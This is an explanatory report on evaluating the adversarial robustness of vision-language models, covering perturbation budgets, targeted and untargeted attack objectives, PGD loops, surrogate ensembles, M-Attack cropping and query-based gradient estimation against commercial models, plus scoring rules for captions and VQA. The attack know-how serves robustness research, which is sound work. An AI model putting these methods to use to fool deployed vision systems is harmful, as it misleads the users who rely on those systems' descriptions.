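# Measuring the adversarial robustness of multimodal models with image captioning and visual question answering

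## Adversarial images, vision-language models and the two tasks

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a model get its content wrong. This report covers vision-language models, or multimodal models, which take an image and some text and produce text. Researchers measure their robustness by giving them altered images and counting how often the output is wrong.

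In September 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues did this with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* Given the request "Describe this image", Bard wrote that one unaltered photograph showed "a common ostrich walking across a dirt road". It wrote that the altered copy showed two adults and two children walking down a dirt road. Dong and colleagues counted this attack as a success because Bard got the main object wrong; a wrong colour or background would not have counted. If they had required a particular false description, chosen beforehand, the same reply might have counted as a failure.

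### From pixels to text

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how LLaVA, a fairly simple open model from 2023, processes a picture. The software crops the picture to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. A vision encoder produces one vector, or embedding, for each patch. (The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions.) A connecting layer then converts each vector to the size that the language model uses for words. This layer is a single matrix in the original design, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), while *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes it as a small neural network. The converted vectors, called "visual tokens", join the vectors for the user's words in one sequence, and the language model writes its reply from that sequence one token at a time.

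Newer models keep the same overall design but change its components. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL enter the language model's context like any other token embedding. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connecting layer that compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one visual token, and extra connections that carry vectors from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Some older models, such as Flamingo and BLIP-2, have more elaborate connecting layers.

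For one image x and one text c, the whole chain is

reply = g( f( E(x), c ) ),

where E is the vision encoder, f the step that combines image and text, and g the language model. This is a simplified form of the notation in Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. An attacker who can touch only the picture replaces x with x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, and everything after that follows from the ordinary working of the model. The encoder computes different vectors, the connecting layer passes the difference along, and the language model builds its reply on it. There is no second route by which the language model could check the picture. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, make this point about Qwen3-VL: its visual tokens are all the visual input that the language part receives. So the language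 part need not malfunction at all. If the vectors for an ostrich have come to resemble the vectors for people, then "people" is a sensible thing to write.

Jain and colleagues trace much of the weakness to the encoder. Developers often use an encoder pretrained on a large image collection, and it brings with it the susceptibility to small pixel changes that researchers found long ago in image classifiers.

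### The perturbation budget

Without some limit on δ the exercise would be pointless, since anyone can change a model's description of an ostrich by pasting in a photograph of people. The usual limit is the ℓ∞ constraint. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, it reads

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, with every value of x + δ still between 0 and 1.

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest absolute change to any single value in the image, and ε is the perturbation budget.

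Ordinary image files store each colour channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 16/255 lets an attacker change each value by up to 16 levels in either direction. If a pixel has red 200, green 120 and blue 250, the attacker can set red anywhere from 184 to 216, green from 104 to 136, and blue from 234 to 255, where the scale ends. On the 0-to-1 scale, red starts at 0.784 and can move by up to 0.063, about 6% of the full range. At 4/255 the limit is 1.6% of the range, and at 1/255 each value can change by at most one level.

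The constraint doesn't limit how many values may change, and in practice nearly all of them do. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and at 16/255 the attacker can choose among as many as 33 settings for each. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 25.2 decibels for its images at this budget. This corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 14 levels out of a maximum of 16, so the perturbation changes most of the picture by most of the permitted amount. The budget doesn't guarantee that people won't notice such changes, although papers tend to call them imperceptible. Visibility also depends on the picture and the pattern of the noise.

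### Goals and access

The source image is the clean picture that the attacker starts from. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way that the success rule accepts. The ostrich case was untargeted, since the attack did not require Bard to report people in particular. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces the output that the attacker chose.

The choice is often a second picture, the target image, whose content the model is supposed to report. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, alter a source photograph of a dog until Qwen3-VL describes a cat, the subject of their target photograph. The choice can also be a sentence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) wanted a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair to be described as "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911", and the model BLIP-2 described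 it as a pencil drawing of a sports car. Most people would probably count that as a hit, but it would fail a check for the word "Porsche".

An attack can disturb a model's replies far more often than it introduces the attacker's chosen phrase, as Liu and Lao's experiment shows. They compared 6,615 pairs of replies from four open models, with one reply in each pair to a clean image and the other to its perturbed copy. By a mechanical comparison of the texts, the perturbation had disturbed 66.4% of the replies, while only 0.756% contained anything even loosely related to the chosen phrase. The ratio of roughly ninety to one is partly due to their method, one stage of which blurs the chosen phrase. The 66.4% figure is also a generous count of successes even for an untargeted attack, because a disturbed reply isn't always wrong.

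Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the victim model (the model under test). In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's weights and can calculate which way to adjust each pixel slightly. Dong and colleagues did not have Bard's weights, so they ran a transfer attack, in which they computed their images on other, accessible models, called surrogate models, and then tried them on Bard. Researchers still test commercial systems this way. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports attacks computed on three CLIP models and tried on ten victims, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Mini. An attacker who can send the victim many images may also use its replies to improve the perturbation, as Zhao and colleagues did.

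White-box and transfer results support different conclusions. A white-box attack comes closer to showing how small a change can suffice under the best conditions for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues state that their budgets include no margin for moving the image to another model, or for compressing or rescaling it. A transfer attack is closer to what an outsider could do to a commercial product, but its failure is weak evidence that the model is robust, because success depends heavily on how closely the surrogates resemble the victim.

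### Why free text is hard to score

An image classifier is easy to score because it picks one label from a fixed list, and the researcher checks whether that label is right. Captions are harder to score because very different captions can be correct for the same image. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, print several captions that people wrote for a single photograph, including "A cow is standing in a field" and "This horned creature is getting his picture taken". The only word these two share is "is". If a model gave the first before an attack and the second after it, comparing the texts would show an almost total change, although both are correct. This also makes attacks harder to design. Dong and colleagues note that if they only made one correct description less likely, the model could switch to another correct one.

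In visual question answering, the question alone is sometimes enough to produce the right answer. In *VQA*, which introduced a large dataset for the task, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) asked people to answer questions without seeing the images. They got 40.81% right overall and 67.60% on yes/no questions. With the images, overall accuracy was 83.30%. A model can also have a language prior, a tendency to answer based on the question's wording regardless of the image. So if a model still answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana in a perturbed image, it may have withstood the attack, or it may not have been using the image at all.

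Different questions about the same perturbed image can also lead to contradictory conclusions about whether an attack succeeded. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with 469 pairs of source and target images at ε = 4/255, Qwen3-VL answered yes in 80.6% of cases when asked whether the target object was present. With the same images and model, the share fell to 38.2% when the model also had to name the target as the main object and deny that the source object was present.

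### What captioning tests and what VQA tests

In captioning, the model receives an image with no question, or with only a general request such as "Describe this image". *VALD* (2026), which presents a method for detecting attacks, gives the usual argument for captioning as a robustness test, which is that a good caption calls for objects, attributes, spatial relations and the context of the scene, while classification needs only a label. Captioning therefore tests the model's overall account of the image. Its weakness is that the prompt doesn't specify what to mention, so a caption that omits a dog doesn't show that the dog is missing from the model's representation of the image. Zhang and colleagues exclude free description from their strict rule because it leaves open which object the model should present as the main one.

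In visual question answering (VQA), the question determines which fact the model must report, such as how many pizzas there are, what colour the shoe is, or whether it is raining. These are often background details that captions omit. When Agrawal and colleagues gave people a human-written caption instead of the picture, people answered 57.47% of the questions correctly, compared with 83.30% when they saw the picture. The comparison is rough because the caption figure comes from a smaller set of questions. Good results on one task don't establish robustness on the other, because a perturbation might change the answer to "How many?" without changing the caption, or change the animal named in the caption without changing the answer to "Is it daytime?"

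The language prior remains a problem, though VQA-v2, the second version of the VQA dataset, reduces it. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) explains that each question in VQA-v2 has two images with different answers, so a model that ignores the image should get at least one of the pair wrong. *PDA* (2026) cites the reduced language priors as its reason for using VQA-v2 to test a defence.

### CIDEr

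CIDEr measures how closely a caption resembles the captions that people wrote for the same image. It breaks each caption into every sequence of one to four words. A sequence gets more weight the more often it occurs in the caption, and less weight the more images in the dataset have it in their captions, so "ostrich" gets much more weight than "in a". For each sequence length, CIDEr computes the cosine similarity between the weights for the model's caption and those for each human caption. It then averages the results over the human captions and the four sequence lengths.

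A widely used version, CIDEr-D, is part of the evaluation software for Microsoft COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, most with five human captions. CIDEr-D multiplies the score by 10, so the maximum is 10, but actual scores are far lower. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) scored a further human caption against the five existing ones and got an average of 0.854, because there are, in their words, "many equivalent ways to say essentially the same thing".

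CIDEr-D also penalises any difference in length between the caption and a human reference. It multiplies the score by exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in words. A caption 6 words too long keeps 61% of its score, and one 12 words too long keeps about 14%. A chatbot's 60-word paragraph, compared with a 10-word reference, keeps almost none of its score, however accurate it is, so an attack can barely lower it further. *CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) found that CIDEr-D does not work properly on datasets whose descriptions are much longer than COCO's. A drop in CIDEr-D is evidence of damage only if the model's captions were about as long as the references before the attack. Even then, the score can fall because the caption names the wrong animal or because it phrases a correct description unusually, and CIDEr-D does not distinguish between the two.

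### VQA accuracy

For VQA, Agrawal and colleagues collected answers from ten annotators for each question and scored a model's answer by

accuracy = min( number of annotators who gave that answer / 3, 1 ).

Suppose the question is about the colour of a wall, and six annotators wrote "white", three "tan" and one "off-white". An answer of "white" or "tan" scores 1, "off-white" scores 1/3 and "blue" scores 0. The published scores are a little stricter because the standard procedure leaves out each annotator in turn and averages the ten results, which gives "tan" 0.9 and "off-white" 0.3.

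The match must be exact after the software removes capitals, punctuation and articles and turns number words into digits. *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey, notes that exact matching can mark "dog" as wrong where the label is "dogs". A whole sentence that contains the right word would fail too. The formula can also be too lenient. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), an earlier review, points out that if five annotators say "yes" and five say "no", both answers get full marks.

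A more serious problem for robustness tests is that models can score well without using the image. On the original dataset, answering "yes" to every yes/no question scored 70.81% on those questions. A network that Agrawal and colleagues trained on the questions alone reached 50.39% over all question types, and adding the image raised this to only 57.75%. An attack that stopped the second network from using the image at all might therefore have lowered its accuracy by less than eight points. The same drop would be minor damage to a modern model, which depends on the image for much more of its score. The accuracy formula also measures only agreement with the annotators, so a separate check is needed to determine whether the new answer is the one the attacker wanted.

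## How the perturbed images are made

To make a perturbed image, the attacker first chooses an objective, a number computed from the image that should rise as the attack nears its goal. Software then searches for pixel changes that raise this number, working in many small steps and keeping every change within the budget ε. The success rate in an evaluation therefore depends on the objective and the quality of the search as well as on the model.

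### What the attacker optimises

The simplest objective involves no text. For their main attack on Bard, Dong and colleagues moved the image's embedding as far as possible from where it started:

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here E is a vision encoder that the attacker can run, and ‖ ‖ without a subscript is the ordinary distance between two vectors. The attack is untargeted, meaning the attacker doesn't choose what the model should report instead. Disrupting the embedding is bound to affect the reply, as Dong and colleagues reasoned, but the model might still answer "ostrich" or make a vague remark about a blurry picture.

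They also tried an objective at the other end of the chain, which raises the likelihood of a target sentence:

maximise log p(y₁ | x + δ, c) + log p(y₂ | x + δ, c, y₁) + … + log p(y_L | x + δ, c, y₁, …, y_{L−1}), with the same limit on δ.

The target sentence consists of the words y₁ to y_L, c is the prompt, and p is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to each word, given the image, the prompt and the preceding words. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the model assigns the words of "a sleeping cat" probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.6, the phrase has a probability of 0.006, which the attacker tries to increase.

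The attack targets one particular sentence, although any wrong main object would have counted as a success. The more obvious plan is to make the correct caption less likely. Lowering the probability of the correct answer works on image classifiers because they have one right label, and any probability it loses goes to wrong ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, found this so effective on classifiers that they cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 to keep success rates from reaching 100%.

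An image can have many correct captions. Suppose a model gives "an ostrich walking across a dirt road" a probability of 3% and spreads most of the rest over "a large bird on a path", "an ostrich outdoors" and thousands of other accurate captions. If the attacker pushes the 3% down to almost nothing, the model will write one of the others, so the objective will be close to its best possible value while the caption is still correct. Raising the probability of a wrong caption avoids this problem, because the added probability has to come from the other captions, including the correct ones.

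On Bard, moving the image's embedding away from the original succeeded for 22 of 100 images, while optimizing for a target sentence succeeded for 10. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do, so a perturbation computed through a small open language model transfers poorly to a much larger commercial one.

Most recent targeted attacks use a target image, x′, and pull the embedding towards that:

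maximise cos( E(x + δ), E(x′) ), again with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The cosine similarity, cos, is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the perturbed image's vector is close enough to the target image's, the model may also answer questions about the perturbed image as it would about the target.

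AttackVLM, the 2023 method of Zhao and colleagues, starts from a target sentence, generates an image of it, and uses that image as the target. An attacker could also optimize the perturbed image to match the sentence directly, since CLIP's text and image encoders produce comparable vectors. Zhao and colleagues tried both. On one CLIP model, unrelated clean photographs had an average similarity of 0.142 to the target sentence, and generated pictures of the sentence had 0.313. Perturbed images reached 0.302 when optimized to match the generated picture. When optimized to match the sentence, they reached 0.570, far above the generated pictures themselves.

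Yet the sentence-matched images were less effective against other models. Zhao and colleagues measured how similar each victim model's replies were to the target sentence. For MiniGPT-4, an open model, the average similarity was 0.417 with clean images, 0.443 with sentence-matched images and 0.522 with picture-matched ones. The researchers attributed the difference to overfitting. The search had presumably found something peculiar to the surrogate.

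### The gradient loop

The search usually uses some version of projected gradient descent (PGD), whatever the objective. It starts with the source image and repeats the same few steps.

The software first computes the objective for the current image, and then its gradient. The gradient has one number for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the objective would rise if that value rose slightly. The software gets these numbers by working backwards through the model, which is why the attacker needs the weights. It then keeps only the sign of each number and moves every pixel value by a fixed step, up where the sign is positive and down where it is negative. Finally it clips the result: a value more than ε away from the source goes back to the limit, and a value that has left the 0-to-1 scale goes back to the end of the scale. With α for the step size and ∇ for the gradient, one round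 is

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇), −ε, ε ).

Ignoring the size of the gradient makes sense under an ℓ∞ budget because each pixel value can change by the full allowed amount, whatever its influence, without reducing how far the others can change.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, give typical settings for their method, M-Attack: a step of one level out of 255, a maximum total change of 16 levels, and 300 rounds. A red value of 200 that is pushed up every round reaches 216 after 16 rounds and stays there unless the gradient changes sign. They also tried two more elaborate update rules, one of which carries over part of the earlier gradients. These succeeded on GPT-4o 93% and 95% of the time, compared with 95% for the plain rule.

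Two attacks with the same ε can change an image by different amounts, so perturbations compared "at equal budget" are not always equally visible. At ε = 16/255, Li and colleagues measured an average change of about 8 levels per value for M-Attack and about 15 for the method that Dong and colleagues had used on Bard.

Testing images with unrounded pixel values can also inflate results. The loop may produce fractional pixel levels, while ordinary picture files store whole ones. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of attacks on classifiers, notes that several studies test the unrounded images, and recommends saving them as PNG or JPG files before testing.

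### Surrogate models for a closed victim

Without the victim's weights there is no gradient to compute, so in a transfer attack the loop runs on surrogate models instead. The main risk is the overfitting that appeared in AttackVLM, and the usual remedy is to use several surrogates at once. With N surrogate encoders E₁ to E_N, the target-image objective becomes an average:

maximise (1/N) · [ cos( E₁(x + δ), E₁(x′) ) + … + cos( E_N(x + δ), E_N(x′) ) ].

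A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one encoder now gains little, because the others don't respond to it. Liu and colleagues compare the surrogates to training data, since an image that works on many different models is more likely to work on one the attacker has never seen.

Dong and colleagues checked this on Bard with 20 images. The attack succeeded for 0% to 5% of them with a single surrogate encoder, depending on the encoder. It succeeded for 10% to 15% with two encoders and 20% with all three. The success rate rose consistently with the number of encoders, but each image accounts for five percentage points, so the full range is zero to four images.

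Larger experiments point the same way. Liu and colleagues used up to 64 image classifiers as surrogates and tested the images on classifiers outside that set. The success rate fitted the formula

ASR = a · log T + b,

where T is the number of surrogates and a and b are constants that depend on the case. Every doubling of T therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, which can only go on until the rate gets near 100%. The pattern also held when they tried such images on three open vision-language models, and again when they used up to 12 CLIP encoders against commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The slope a differed a lot between vision-language models. With few surrogates the results also varied widely according to which ones they had picked. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports higher success for every attack it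 covers as the number of surrogate classifiers grows from four to six and then eight.

Adding surrogates helps less if their gradients are simply averaged. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different models often point in conflicting directions, so their average shrinks as the ensemble grows. With tens of surrogates, the average came close to zero and the search stalled. The researchers recommend update rules that favour directions the surrogates share. In their tests, plain averaging still improved with more models but fell well behind these rules.

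The choice of surrogates can also affect how robust a victim looks. M-Attack uses three CLIP encoders, which divide the image into patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels a side, respectively. When Li and colleagues left out the encoder with 32-pixel patches, the success rate fell from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o and from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5. A test with only the other two encoders might have led someone to conclude that Claude 3.5 was almost immune.

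### Random cropping in M-Attack

Li and colleagues developed M-Attack by examining failed perturbations. These looked much like uniform noise and lacked clear detail from the target image. Some of the victim models' responses were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", which suggests that the models detected a disturbance but no new content.

M-Attack changes the loop only by working on a random crop of the image in each round. The software cuts out a random rectangle covering between half and all of the current image and enlarges it to full size. It computes the similarity and the gradient for this crop and updates only the pixels inside it. It normally crops the target image in the same way. Because each round uses a different rectangle, many different parts of the picture each have to resemble the target on their own. Pixels near the centre fall inside most of the rectangles,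 so the target's content builds up there.

Li and colleagues tested what the cropping contributed by comparing it with matching the whole source image to the whole target image. Whole-image matching produced the highest embedding similarity of all the variants but transferred worst to the commercial models. This repeats the AttackVLM result in a different setting. An attacker therefore can't tell from the objective alone whether an image will work on a closed model, and neither can a reader of a paper that reports only similarity on the surrogates.

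Cropping the source image made most of the difference, while cropping the target added little. Rotating or shifting the source also worked fairly well, but changing its colours did not. Crops of only 10% to 40% of the area were too small, and success on GPT-4o dropped to 57%. (These rates come from a judge model's similarity scores, which Li and colleagues report alongside a keyword measure.)

Some of the same researchers later tried to fix a weakness in M-Attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients from successive rounds and found them nearly at right angles, even where the crops overlapped heavily. This means that much of what one round adds has little to do with what the next one adds. They attribute this partly to the fixed grid that the encoders use to divide an image into patches.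 A slight shift puts different pixels into every patch, which changes the whole pattern of the gradient.

The revised method, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops in each round. It also replaces the heavy cropping of the target with mild changes to the target and to a few similar images. On GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 40% to 60%. M-Attack-V2 also uses four surrogates instead of three, so the averaging doesn't account for the whole gain. In separate runs of the full method, removing only the averaging lowered the success rate from 68% to 57%. Adding two more surrogates of different types raised the rate in the main comparison from 60% to 73%.

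### Using the victim's replies

The attacker can also estimate the missing gradient from the victim's replies. In the second stage of AttackVLM, Zhao and colleagues start from an image made by transfer. They add 100 different faint random patterns to it, send each copy to the victim, and measure how similar each reply is to the target sentence. The estimate is

∇ ≈ (1/Qσ) · Σ [ s(x + δ + σuₙ) − s(x + δ) ] · uₙ,

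where uₙ is the n-th random pattern, σ its strength, Q the number of patterns (here 100), and s the similarity between the victim's reply and the target sentence. A pattern that brings the reply closer to the target gets a positive weight, and one that takes it further away gets a negative weight. The weighted sum stands in for the gradient, and the loop continues as before within the same total budget of 8/255.

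The results for one victim model, Img2Prompt, are especially useful for judging failed attacks, because a researcher who had stopped after the transfer stage would have had no hint of how much the query stage could change its replies. On clean images, its replies had an average similarity of 0.461 to the target sentences. Transfer alone raised this to only 0.476, so the model seemed almost unaffected, but the query stage raised it to 0.791. For LLaVA the corresponding figures were 0.388, 0.400 and 0.542. Some of the increase may be due to the scoring, because the query stage optimises a text similarity much like the one Zhao and colleagues report, but that alone would hardly explain the rise from 0.476 to 0.791.

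### Why a failed attack does not show robustness

A model is robust on a given image, for a given budget and success rule, if no permitted perturbation makes its reply meet the rule. One successful perturbation proves that the model is not robust on that image. A failed attack proves very little, because it tried one perturbation, or a few, out of an enormous number. For any set of images, then,

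share of images on which the model is robust ≤ 1 − attack success rate.

An attack result gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how loose it can be by comparing seven targeted transfer attacks on the same ten commercial models, all at 16/255. An attack counted as successful if a judge model gave a similarity score above 0.5 to the victim model's captions of the perturbed image and the target image.

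| Attack | Number of surrogates | Average success rate over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| COA | 1 | 0.6% |
| AnyAttack | 3 | 2.1% |
| M-Attack | 3 | 36.2% |
| FOA-Attack | 3 | 44.0% |
| MPCAttack | 5 | 64.6% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 65.5% |
| O-Attack | 3 | 77.1% |

O-Attack is Nie and colleagues' method, and it uses the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack as surrogates. Earlier attacks compare only the final output of each encoder, while O-Attack also compares the outputs of several late layers. It uses captions of both images as well as the target image itself. During the search, it switches off random parts of the surrogates and favours perturbations on which the surrogates agree.

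M-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 on 29.1% of the image pairs, so the model could be robust on at most 70.9% of them. O-Attack succeeded on 77.2%, which lowers that upper bound to 22.8%. Nie and colleagues ran the competing attacks themselves, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than other people's, so the gaps between attacks could be somewhat smaller than the table suggests. The 22.8% bound would still hold, because it is calculated from O-Attack's results alone. But if the judge model accepts replies that don't really describe the target, the success rate is too high and the bound too low.

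A weak attack can also give the wrong order of robustness among models. Of the ten models, M-Attack had its lowest success rate against Step 3.7, at 17.0%, and its fourth lowest against MiMo V2.5, at 31.1%. O-Attack had its lowest success rate against MiMo V2.5, at 62.3%, and succeeded 70.6% of the time against Step 3.7.

Likewise, a low success rate at a small budget does not show that a model is safe at that budget. Zhao, Li and colleagues report that every transfer attack they tested, including their own, remained weak against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at 4/255. But at the same budget, the white-box attack by Zhang and colleagues made Qwen3-VL report the target object in most cases, so changes of that size can be enough for at least one modern model. A low rate can also be due to the attack. At 8/255 on GPT-5.4, Nie and colleagues measured success rates of 16% for M-Attack and 52% for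 O-Attack.

Researchers can tighten the bound on robustness by running several strong attacks and counting an image as a failure for the model if any of them succeeds. Results for a closed model should also include the test date, because the provider may change the model without renaming it.

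## Scoring a caption by the categories it mentions

A simple way to judge whether an attack worked is to check whether the model's caption for the perturbed image mentions the category shown in the source image, and whether it mentions a category that isn't shown there. This needs no human reference captions and works for captions of any length, so it avoids the main problems of CIDEr. But a caption can mention both categories or neither, and researchers have scored such captions in different ways.

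### Four rules and five captions

Suppose an attacker perturbs photographs of butterflies to make a model report a parrot. Butterfly is the original category and parrot is the wrong one. A researcher could score the captions by any of four rules:

- Rule A: the attack succeeds if the caption omits the original category.
- Rule B: the attack succeeds if the caption mentions the wrong category.
- Rule C: the attack succeeds if the caption omits the original category and also mentions the wrong one.
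- Rule D: the model succeeds if the caption mentions the original category and doesn't mention the wrong one.

The table applies these rules to five invented captions, going only by whether the words "butterfly" and "parrot" appear.

| Caption | A: butterfly missing | B: parrot present | C: butterfly missing, parrot present | D: butterfly present, parrot missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a butterfly | no | no | no | yes |
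| a parrot | yes | yes | yes | no |
| a parrot beside a butterfly | no | yes | no | no |
| a blurry pattern | yes | no | no | no |
| an orange insect | yes | no | no | no |
| Share of "yes" | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

The attack success rate for the same five captions is therefore 60%, 40% or 20%, depending on the rule. Under rule D, the model succeeds on one caption in five.

The rate for rule D is 20%, which can't be found by subtracting an attack success rate from 100%. That would give 40% from rule A, 60% from rule B and 80% from rule C. A caption fails rule D if it leaves out the butterfly or adds a parrot, and each of the other rules counts only some of these failures as successful attacks. Under rule A, "a parrot beside a butterfly" is a failed attack because it mentions the butterfly. Under rule B, "a blurry pattern" and "an orange insect" are failed attacks because neither mentions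 a parrot. All three captions are failed attacks under rule C.

If the letters stand for the four rates, they are related by

100% − D = A + B − C.

Adding A and B counts "a parrot" twice, once for the missing butterfly and once for the parrot, so the formula subtracts C. In the example, 60% + 40% − 20% = 80%, which is the share of captions that fail rule D.

Readers can therefore work out D from a paper that reports A, B and C. Any one of those rates alone only limits the range of possible values for D. If 60% of captions omit the butterfly, D is at most 40%, and D is zero if all the other captions add a parrot. If readers know only that 20% of captions meet rule C, D could be anything from 0% to 80%.

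Rule A suits an untargeted attack, where the attacker only wants the caption to omit the butterfly. Rules B and C suit a targeted attack, and C is stricter because the caption has to mention the parrot instead of the butterfly. Rule D is probably closest to what users want, since a caption that mentions an imaginary parrot is wrong even if it also mentions the butterfly.

An untargeted attack has no chosen wrong category, so using rules B to D requires checking the caption for any category that the image doesn't show. CHAIR, a metric from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), does this for captions of unattacked images. It measures the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the image and the share of sentences that mention at least one such object. If a caption mentions a dog, a frisbee and a car, but the image shows only the dog and the frisbee, one of the three mentioned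 objects is a hallucination.

CHAIR counts an object as present in a picture if COCO's annotators outlined it or if people mentioned it in their captions. Using only one of these sources inflated the hallucination rate. The same error could occur in an attack test, where a model that correctly mentions something the annotators overlooked would look as if the attack had fooled it.

### Rule C on COCO photographs

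Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, use rule C to score captions in CrossVLAD, a benchmark of 3,000 COCO photographs. They write it as

S = 1 if c_t ∈ caption and c_s ∉ caption, otherwise S = 0,

where c_s is the original category and c_t is the target. The targets come from a list of 79 pairs of categories, such as bicycle to motorcycle and cat to dog.

They selected the photographs so that clean captions would rarely meet the rule. They left out images that might contain the target category, since a photograph of a cat with a dog in the corner could meet half the rule without any attack. The original object also had to fill between 10% and 50% of the image and appear in at least three of the five human captions. A model would normally mention an object that most people mention, so its absence from an attacked image's caption is better evidence that the attack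 caused the omission.

The three models tested, OFA, UnifiedIO-2 and Florence-2, are open models that handle several visual tasks. Without an attack, they met rule C on only 0.2% to 0.5% of the images. An attack from the Bard study, which raises the probability of a target sentence, had a success rate of 50.8% for OFA, 93.4% for UnifiedIO-2 and 93.5% for Florence-2 at ε = 16/255. When Florence-2 instead had to classify the part of the picture that contained the object, the same attack made it give the target category in only 34.6% of cases. So even a strict rule for captions can overstate how much an attack has changed a model's recognition of an object.

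The very low success rate on clean images shows that rule C produces few false successes, but it doesn't measure how many real successes the rule misses. For example, if the target is a dog and the model writes "a puppy on a sofa", the formula, taken literally, gives 0.

### Synonyms and broader terms

Literal matching can also mark a correct caption as wrong. If a model calls the butterfly "a monarch", rule A counts the attack as a success because the word "butterfly" is missing. Literal matching will also find category names where they mean something else. "Hot dog" contains "dog", and "an orange insect" contains "orange", which is a COCO category for the fruit.

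CHAIR handles synonyms with a prepared list for each COCO object. This is practical for a few dozen everyday categories but harder when the images show particular species or unusual objects. The alternative is to have a language model, called a judge model, read each reply and decide whether it mentions the thing being checked. Liu and Lao chose a judge model because word matching misses replies that express the attacker's idea in other words.

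No list can determine how to score broader terms. "An orange insect" may accurately describe the butterfly. If the researcher accepts "insect" as a mention of the original category, attack success under rule A falls from 60% to 40%, and model success under rule D rises from 20% to 40%. The rates under rules B and C don't change.

When a caption uses a broader term, a reasonable test is whether that term excludes the wrong category. If an attack is meant to turn a butterfly into a parrot, "insect" shows that it failed, because no parrot is an insect, but "animal" fits both. Similarly, if an attack is meant to turn a cat into a dog, "a pet on a sofa" doesn't show whether the attack had any effect.

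The count can vary greatly with the breadth of the match, as Liu and Lao found with their chosen phrases. Of 6,615 replies to perturbed images, 2 contained the phrase word for word or nearly so. The count rose to 19 when they included variants of the same kind, such as "account number" for "card number", and to 50 when they included anything on the same theme, such as "PRESIDENT" for a claim about a stolen election.

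*Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021) has a more extreme example. Its main test counted an attack as successful if the caption was similar enough to a target caption, according to a standard text-similarity score. The researchers then searched the captions from failed attacks for keywords, which were words that the target caption shared with an image classifier's top three guesses. Almost 94% of these captions contained at least one keyword, and the researchers counted those attacks as successful too. If half of all attacks had passed the similarity test, this change would have raised the success rate from 50% to about 97%.

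### Negation, hedging and several objects

A caption can mention a thing without claiming that it is in the picture. "This is a parrot, not a butterfly" is about the best result the attacker could hope for, but literal matching scores it as a failed attack under rules A and C because it contains both words. Under rule B, "A butterfly, with no parrot in sight" counts as a successful attack even though it is correct. Few models would write that second caption unprompted, but one might if the request mentioned parrots.

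Hedged captions cause a similar problem. "This could be a butterfly or a parrot" has the same literal score as "a parrot beside a butterfly", although it describes only one animal. If the researcher decides that a hedge doesn't count as a mention, the caption scores the same as "a blurry pattern". The attack then succeeds under rule A and fails under rule B, the reverse of the literal result. Either policy seems defensible to me as long as the researcher chooses it before seeing the captions.

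A picture with several objects raises a different problem. A caption may leave out the butterfly because it describes the flower instead, and under rule A this looks like a successful attack. Dong and colleagues avoid some of this by considering only the main object, but someone has to decide which object that is, and for "a parrot beside a butterfly" there is no obvious answer.

A judge model can take account of the whole sentence, although it makes errors of its own. The scoring rule is then the exact question the judge is given. For the caption "a parrot, not a butterfly", the judge should answer yes to "Does the caption mention a butterfly?" but no to "Does the caption claim that the picture shows a butterfly?"

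### Vague captions and refusals

"A blurry pattern" and "I can't help with this image" both mention neither category. If a model responded to every attacked image with a refusal, the attack success rate would be 100% under rule A and 0% under rules B and C. Neither figure describes the result well, because the attack stopped the model from captioning the images but didn't cause it to produce false captions.

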